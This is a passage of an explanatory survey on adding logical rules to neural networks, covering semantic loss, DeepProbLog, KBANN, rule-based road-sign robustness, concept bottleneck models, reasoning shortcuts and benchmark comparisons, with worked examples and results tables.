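A logical rule is either true or false, so it gives the optimiser no slope to follow. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, get around this by using probabilities. They treat each output $p_i$ of the network as the probability that one statement is true, and calculate how likely the statements are to obey the rule if one draws each of them at random:

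$$L(\alpha, p) = -\ln \sum_{x\, \models\, \alpha}\;\; \prod_{i:\,x_i=1} p_i \prod_{i:\,x_i=0} (1-p_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rule, and the sum runs over every combination $x$ of true and false statements that obeys it. Training adds this semantic loss, times a weight, to the ordinary loss.

Suppose the rule is that exactly one lamp of a traffic light is on, and the network gives red a probability of 0.8, amber 0.3 and green 0.1. The probability that only red is on is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504. For only amber it is 0.054, and for only green 0.014. These add up to 0.572, so the loss is 0.56. If the probabilities move closer to 0 or 1, to 0.95, 0.05 and 0.02, the loss falls to 0.12. Swapping the red and green values would give the same loss, because the rule doesn't depend on which lamp is really on.

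The same formula works for the rule that a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. With probabilities of 0.9 for a pedestrian, 0.2 for a red light and 0.6 for stopping, the chance of breaking the rule is 0.92 × 0.4 = 0.368, and the loss is 0.46. Training can reduce the loss by raising the probability of stopping, but also by lowering the probability of a pedestrian who is really there. Lowering that probability from 0.9 to 0.1 cuts the loss to 0.12.

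Xu and colleagues tested the exactly-one rule on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10. They kept the labels of only some training pictures, but applied the rule to the unlabelled ones too. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Pictures | Labels used | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100 | 78.5 | 98.4 |
| Digits | All | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Clothing | 100 | 69.5 | 86.7 |
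| Clothing | All | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 77.1 | 81.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | All | 91.0 | 90.9 |

The rule pushes the network to favour a single class for each unlabelled picture, which improves the decision boundary. It makes no difference when all the labels are available, because a network that fits every label already satisfies the rule. The gain on digits doesn't depend on logic, since an older penalty that only discourages undecided answers reached 96.3% with 100 labels.

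More complicated rules helped even with full labels. In one task, a network had to mark the shortest route through a grid of 16 points, some of whose connections were missing. Without the rule that the marked connections must form a route, 7.0% of its answers were routes and 5.6% were entirely correct. With the rule, these figures rose to 69.9% and 28.5%, so more than half of the valid routes were still wrong.

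### Building the rule into the last layer

A penalty applies only during training, so the network can still break the rule on a new picture. To prevent this, engineers can make the rule the last layer of the network. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, describe such a system, DeepProbLog. The trainable part calculates the probability of each combination of concepts $c$ in a picture $x$, and the fixed part adds up the combinations that lead to an answer $y$:

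$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(y \mid c)\, P(c \mid x)$$

If the car should stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light, a 0.9 probability of a pedestrian and a 0.2 probability of a red light give a 92% probability of stopping. The car no longer has a separate output for stopping that could contradict the concepts. The probability of stopping is a sum over combinations of concepts, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations, so DeepProbLog first rewrites the rule in a more compact form.

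Both methods belong to neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning.

### Approximate rules for DNA

The idea is much older than today's image networks. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, a program that turns a set of rules into a neural network and then trains it on examples. Towell and Shavlik tested it on DNA sequences, but their question of how much an imperfect rule can add to labelled data also matters for images.

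One task was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. The rules came from the biological literature. They require a promoter to have a "contact" region and a suitable "conformation", and contact requires certain letters near two positions in the sequence.

KBANN makes one unit for each conclusion and sets the weights so that the network gives the same answers as the rules. For a conclusion with two conditions, for example, each condition could have weight 4 and the unit a threshold of 6, so that the unit switches on only when both hold. KBANN then adds weak connections to the other units and letters, and ordinary training adjusts all the weights. Training can therefore change the rules KBANN starts with, whereas DeepProbLog keeps its rules fixed.

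The second task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts that it cuts out. The table compares KBANN with an untutored network, which had the same examples but no rules:

| Task | Error of the rules alone | KBANN's error, few examples | KBANN's error, most examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 50% | About 20 points lower | About 4 points lower |
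| Splice junctions | 39% | About 20 points lower | About 2 points higher |

The promoter rules were useless by themselves because they were so strict that they rejected all 106 sequences, half of which were promoters. Yet they contained enough information for KBANN to come within five percentage points of its final error rate after about 15 examples. A network trained without the rules needed more than 50 to get that close to its own final error rate. The splice-junction rules became a slight handicap when there were many training examples. Towell and Shavlik suggest that they kept the network from finding a better solution that differed from the rules.

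They also damaged the promoter rules on purpose. KBANN still did better than the untutored network when they added one irrelevant condition for every two original ones, or when they deleted up to 10% of the rules. It did worse when they reversed 30% of the conditions. They conclude that people should include a rule that might be useful but leave out one that is definitely false.

### Road signs and their shapes

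A rule can also combine the outputs of separately trained programs. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach to protect a road-sign classifier from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to cause a mistake. For instance, a few stickers on a speed-limit sign might make a network classify it as a stop sign. Because stop signs are octagonal, a simple octagon detector could expose the mistake.

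They use two kinds of rule. A preventive rule names something necessary, as in "a stop sign is octagonal". A permissive rule names something sufficient, such as "a sign with the word STOP on it is a stop sign". The probability of the final answer $o$, which is 1 for a stop sign and 0 otherwise, is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(b_o + w_*\,\mathbb{1}[o = s_*] + \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}[s_i \Rightarrow o] + \sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{1}[o \Rightarrow s_j]\Big),$$

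where $s_*$ is the main network's answer, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the answers of the detectors for permissive and preventive rules, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. The weights $w$ and the constant $b_o$ come from training, so an unreliable detector gets little influence.

Suppose the main network has weight 2 and the octagon rule has weight 3, with no other rules and $b_o = 0$. If the main network's answer is "stop sign" but the detector finds no octagon, the total is 2 for a stop sign and 3 against, which gives a probability of 27%. If the detector does find an octagon, the totals are 5 and 3, and the probability is 88%. The main network alone would give the same probability, because the octagon rule also holds for any sign that isn't a stop sign and so adds 3 to both totals. A preventive rule can only count against an answer, so the system needs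 a permissive rule to recover a stop sign that the main network has missed.

Gürel and colleagues report that their system resisted attacks better than the networks they compared it with, including networks trained on altered pictures. The attacks included physical changes to signs, small changes to many pixels, and kinds of attack the networks had not been trained on. The system also did better on pictures with natural damage such as noise, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures was similar or higher.

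They prove that the combination beats the main network under mild conditions, even if the detectors are weak. But the proof assumes that the programs make mistakes independently, given the true class and whether somebody has altered the picture. That is plausible for a sticker that fools only the main network. But a branch that hides half of a stop sign could mislead both programs, and the octagon rule would then veto a correct answer.

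### Describing a bird before naming it

A person can also choose the concepts and let the network learn the rule that connects them to the answer. A concept bottleneck model first predicts the concepts, then uses only those predictions to predict the answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) applied this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* to 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

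The bottleneck made the classifier somewhat less accurate. An ordinary network got 17.5% of the species wrong, compared with 19.9% when Koh and colleagues trained the concepts and the species together and about 24% when they trained the two parts separately. In grading arthritis from knee X-rays, the bottleneck models were as accurate as the ordinary network or slightly better. A doctor can also correct a concept, such as a bone spur the model wrongly detected, and see the grade change.

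Koh and colleagues then changed the backgrounds behind the birds between training and testing, as in the Waterbirds experiments. The bottleneck models made fewer mistakes than the ordinary network. One likely reason is that many species share each concept. If every species has its own background in training, the background identifies the species perfectly, but a concept such as black wings appears in front of many backgrounds.

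The original annotators labelled the concepts in each photograph separately, but their labels were inconsistent, so Koh and colleagues used the majority label for each species. If most crows in the collection have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) points out that all pictures of a species have identical concept labels as a result, although the original annotations recorded whether each part was visible. A network that recognises the species by any means, including the background, can therefore get every concept right without using the wings. The average concept error of 3% to 4% in these models doesn't rule this out.

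A bottleneck also can't stop a model from using a shortcut that is on the list of concepts. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), two kinds of bottleneck model used background concepts to separate waterbirds from landbirds. Retraining them with only the bird concepts raised performance on the two groups with misleading backgrounds by 6 to 13 points. Deleting the background concepts without retraining worked much less well. In one of the models, it improved recognition of landbirds over water, but recognition of waterbirds collapsed because the remaining weights depended on the background concepts.

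### When a pedestrian counts as a red light

Most systems with hand-written rules are trained only on pictures and final answers, without concept labels. Marconato and colleagues show why the rule may not make the network learn the right concepts, although researchers have often expected it to. Their example is a self-driving car that learns when to stop from the rule about pedestrians and red lights.

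Suppose the network labels every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian. The rule treats the two alike, so the car still stops and goes correctly in every training picture. Now someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for people:

| Scene | Concepts from the network | Car | Ambulance | What the ambulance should do |
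|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Goes | Goes | Go |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stops | Stops | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stops | Goes | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stops | Stops | Stop |

The ambulance drives at the pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the network fits the training answers as well as possible but uses concepts with the wrong meaning. Unlike the shortcuts in earlier sections, it can arise without a misleading correlation in the data. The swap fits perfectly even if the training set contains every possible scene in equal numbers.

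### Counting the ways to be right by accident

Marconato and colleagues also show how to count these shortcuts. They consider every mapping $\alpha$ from the true concepts $g$ to the concepts that the network outputs, and count those that always lead to the correct answer:

$$\sum_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{1}\Big[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\Big],$$

where $\beta$ is the rule. If the count is 1, only the intended concepts fit. The formula assumes that the picture shows the true concepts unambiguously and that the rule gives one answer for each combination.

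The car can face four scenes, each with four possible outputs, which makes 256 mappings. The empty road must come out as "neither", or the car would stop. Each of the other three scenes can come out as "red light", "pedestrian" or "both", since the car stops for all of them. That leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings under which the car always acts correctly, of which 26 are shortcuts.

The same count shows how much each of their remedies would help here:

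| Added requirement | Perfect mappings left |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| The network must be able to redraw the scene from the concepts | 6 |
| The network must also give the right answers for the ambulance | 4 |
| Labels for red lights in every scene | 4 |
| Labels for both concepts in every scene | 1 |
| Each output depends only on its own concept | 1 |

Redrawing forces the network to give different scenes different outputs, but still allows the swap. The ambulance task rules out the swap because the two rules treat the concepts differently. In the four remaining mappings, the network always recognises a pedestrian, but may be wrong about the light when a pedestrian is present.

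The last remedy, called disentanglement, is easy when the concepts appear in separate pictures. A program that adds two handwritten digits can apply the same network to each picture in turn, so neither answer can depend on the other digit. In a street scene, the traffic light and the pedestrian share one picture, so it is much harder to ensure that the output for the light depends only on the light.

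### Tests on digits and sums

Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, logic tensor networks (LTNs, which express rules in fuzzy logic) and a network with the semantic loss to add two handwritten digits. The training data included pictures of every combination of digits and their sums, but not the digits' labels. Between 83% and 100% of the networks that learned to add well still had a reasoning shortcut, but none did when disentanglement was used.

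Disentanglement was not enough when the training data were incomplete. In a harder version, the networks saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even digits or two odd ones. A network trained on these pairs could confuse even digits with odd ones and still get every sum right, since 12, for example, is both 4 + 8 and 3 + 9. The networks' F1 scores were 85% to 99% on the sums but below 1% on the digits.

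The table shows the F1 score for the digits after several remedies. The entropy penalty favours equal use of all the digits. The labels cover some of the concepts.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Redrawing the picture | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
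| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No remedy worked on its own. Two combinations nearly solved the problem for DeepProbLog and LTNs, but none did for the semantic loss, whose best score was 61.5%, with redrawing and labels. Marconato and colleagues suspect that its extra trainable layer for the sums gives it more freedom to compensate for wrong digits. Adding a second rule was more reliable. On another set of digit pairs, networks that learned only sums scored zero on the digits, while those that learned sums and products together scored between 98% and 99.8%.

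### Concept labels in real driving scenes

The most realistic test used BDD-OIA, a collection of pictures from real drives. The network has to predict which of four actions are possible (moving forward, stopping, turning left or turning right) from 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the road is clear. Fixed rules connect the concepts to the actions and to one another. The table gives average F1 scores in per cent:

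| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, no concept labels | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept bottleneck with extra, unlabelled concepts | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Without concept labels, DeepProbLog predicted the actions fairly well but recognised the concepts poorly. For some actions, it gave the same combination of concepts for every scene. Adding labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by 3. An engineer who compared only the action scores would therefore choose the version without labels, even though it was worse at recognising the concepts.

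The last row comes from an older method that has no hand-written rules and learns the connection between concepts and actions. It did better than DeepProbLog with concept labels on both measures. In this test, the rules guaranteed that the predicted actions were consistent with one another and with the predicted concepts, but they did not make the predictions more accurate. The labels were also sometimes poor. For left turns, the annotators had marked many relevant concepts as absent, and no version learned them properly.

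Concept labels are expensive, and Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, discuss cases where labels or redrawing don't remove the problem. Newer work tries to find the shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules, like the one between pedestrian and red light in the stopping rule. In its example, a program must learn four digits from facts about their sums, and all of those facts remain true if 1 and 2 are swapped. A computer can search for such swaps by solving a logic puzzle, at least for small rule sets. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an overview of causes, diagnosis and remedies, includes an impossibility result on bounding the risk from these shortcuts and extends the discussion to concept-based models.

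### When rules raised accuracy

Most papers compare their own method of adding rules with a network that has none. *GLUECons* (Rajaby Faghihi, Nafar and colleagues, AAAI 2023) compares several methods on nine tasks, most of which involve text. Two of the methods add a penalty during training, and one of these estimates the semantic loss from random samples. A third leaves training unchanged and picks the most probable set of answers that obeys the rule.

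In one image classification task with 100 classes in 20 groups, the predicted class must belong to the predicted group. Suppose a network gives "shark" a probability of 0.50 and "dolphin" 0.45, but gives the group "fish" only 0.2 and "aquatic mammals" 0.7. Choosing the most probable class and group separately would give "shark" and "aquatic mammals", which breaks the rule. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.10 for shark and fish and 0.315 for dolphin and aquatic mammals, so the program chooses "dolphin".

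The table shows scores for the three picture tasks in per cent, using F1 for the first two and accuracy for the third. "Penalty" gives the better score from the two training methods. The reduced sets contain 5% of the training data for digits and sums, and 10% for classes and groups.

| Task | Data | No rule | Penalty in training | Rule at prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, exactly one class | Full | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
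| Digits, exactly one class | Reduced | 88.8 | 93.2 | 90.5 |
| Classes and groups | Full | 58.0 | 58.4 | 60.9 |
| Classes and groups | Reduced | 31.3 | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Digits learned from sums | Full | 9.0 | 98.6 | 6.9 |
| Digits learned from sums | Reduced | 10.3 | 95.9 | 10.3 |

The largest gain came where the rule supplied information that the labels lacked. In the last task, the network was given only the sum of each pair of digits, but the rule about sums made it as accurate as a network with a label for every digit. The high score for the digits shows that the network didn't learn a reasoning shortcut, which was possible in this task. Applying the rule only at prediction didn't help, because an untrained network's probabilities contain nothing for the rule to correct.

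On most of the other tasks, applying the rule at prediction worked better than a penalty. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, this raised accuracy from 74.0% to 82.9%, while the penalties added about half a point. When the rule came from outside knowledge or the structure of the answer, the gains tended to be larger with little data. In finding people, organisations and their relations in text, applying the rule at prediction added 3 points with the full data and 9 with a fifth of it. Strong pretrained networks generally benefited less than simple ones on such tasks, perhaps because they had already learned some of what the rules contain.

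Adding a rule doesn't always help much, even when training data is scarce. In *Training Neural Networks with Classification Rules for Incorporating Domain Knowledge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a network to find faults in aircraft braking from tables of measurements, with only 11 training examples of the target fault. They added a penalty for breaking the rule that a long delay between subsystems suggests a fault. The F1 score rose from 46.5% to 49.0%, equivalent to finding about half a fault more among the 20 in the test set.

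Following a rule more closely doesn't always improve a model's answers either. In the comparison by Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues, one penalty reduced rule violations from 0.22% to 0.01% on a task about the consistency of factual beliefs, but the F1 score fell from 94.9% to 94.6%.
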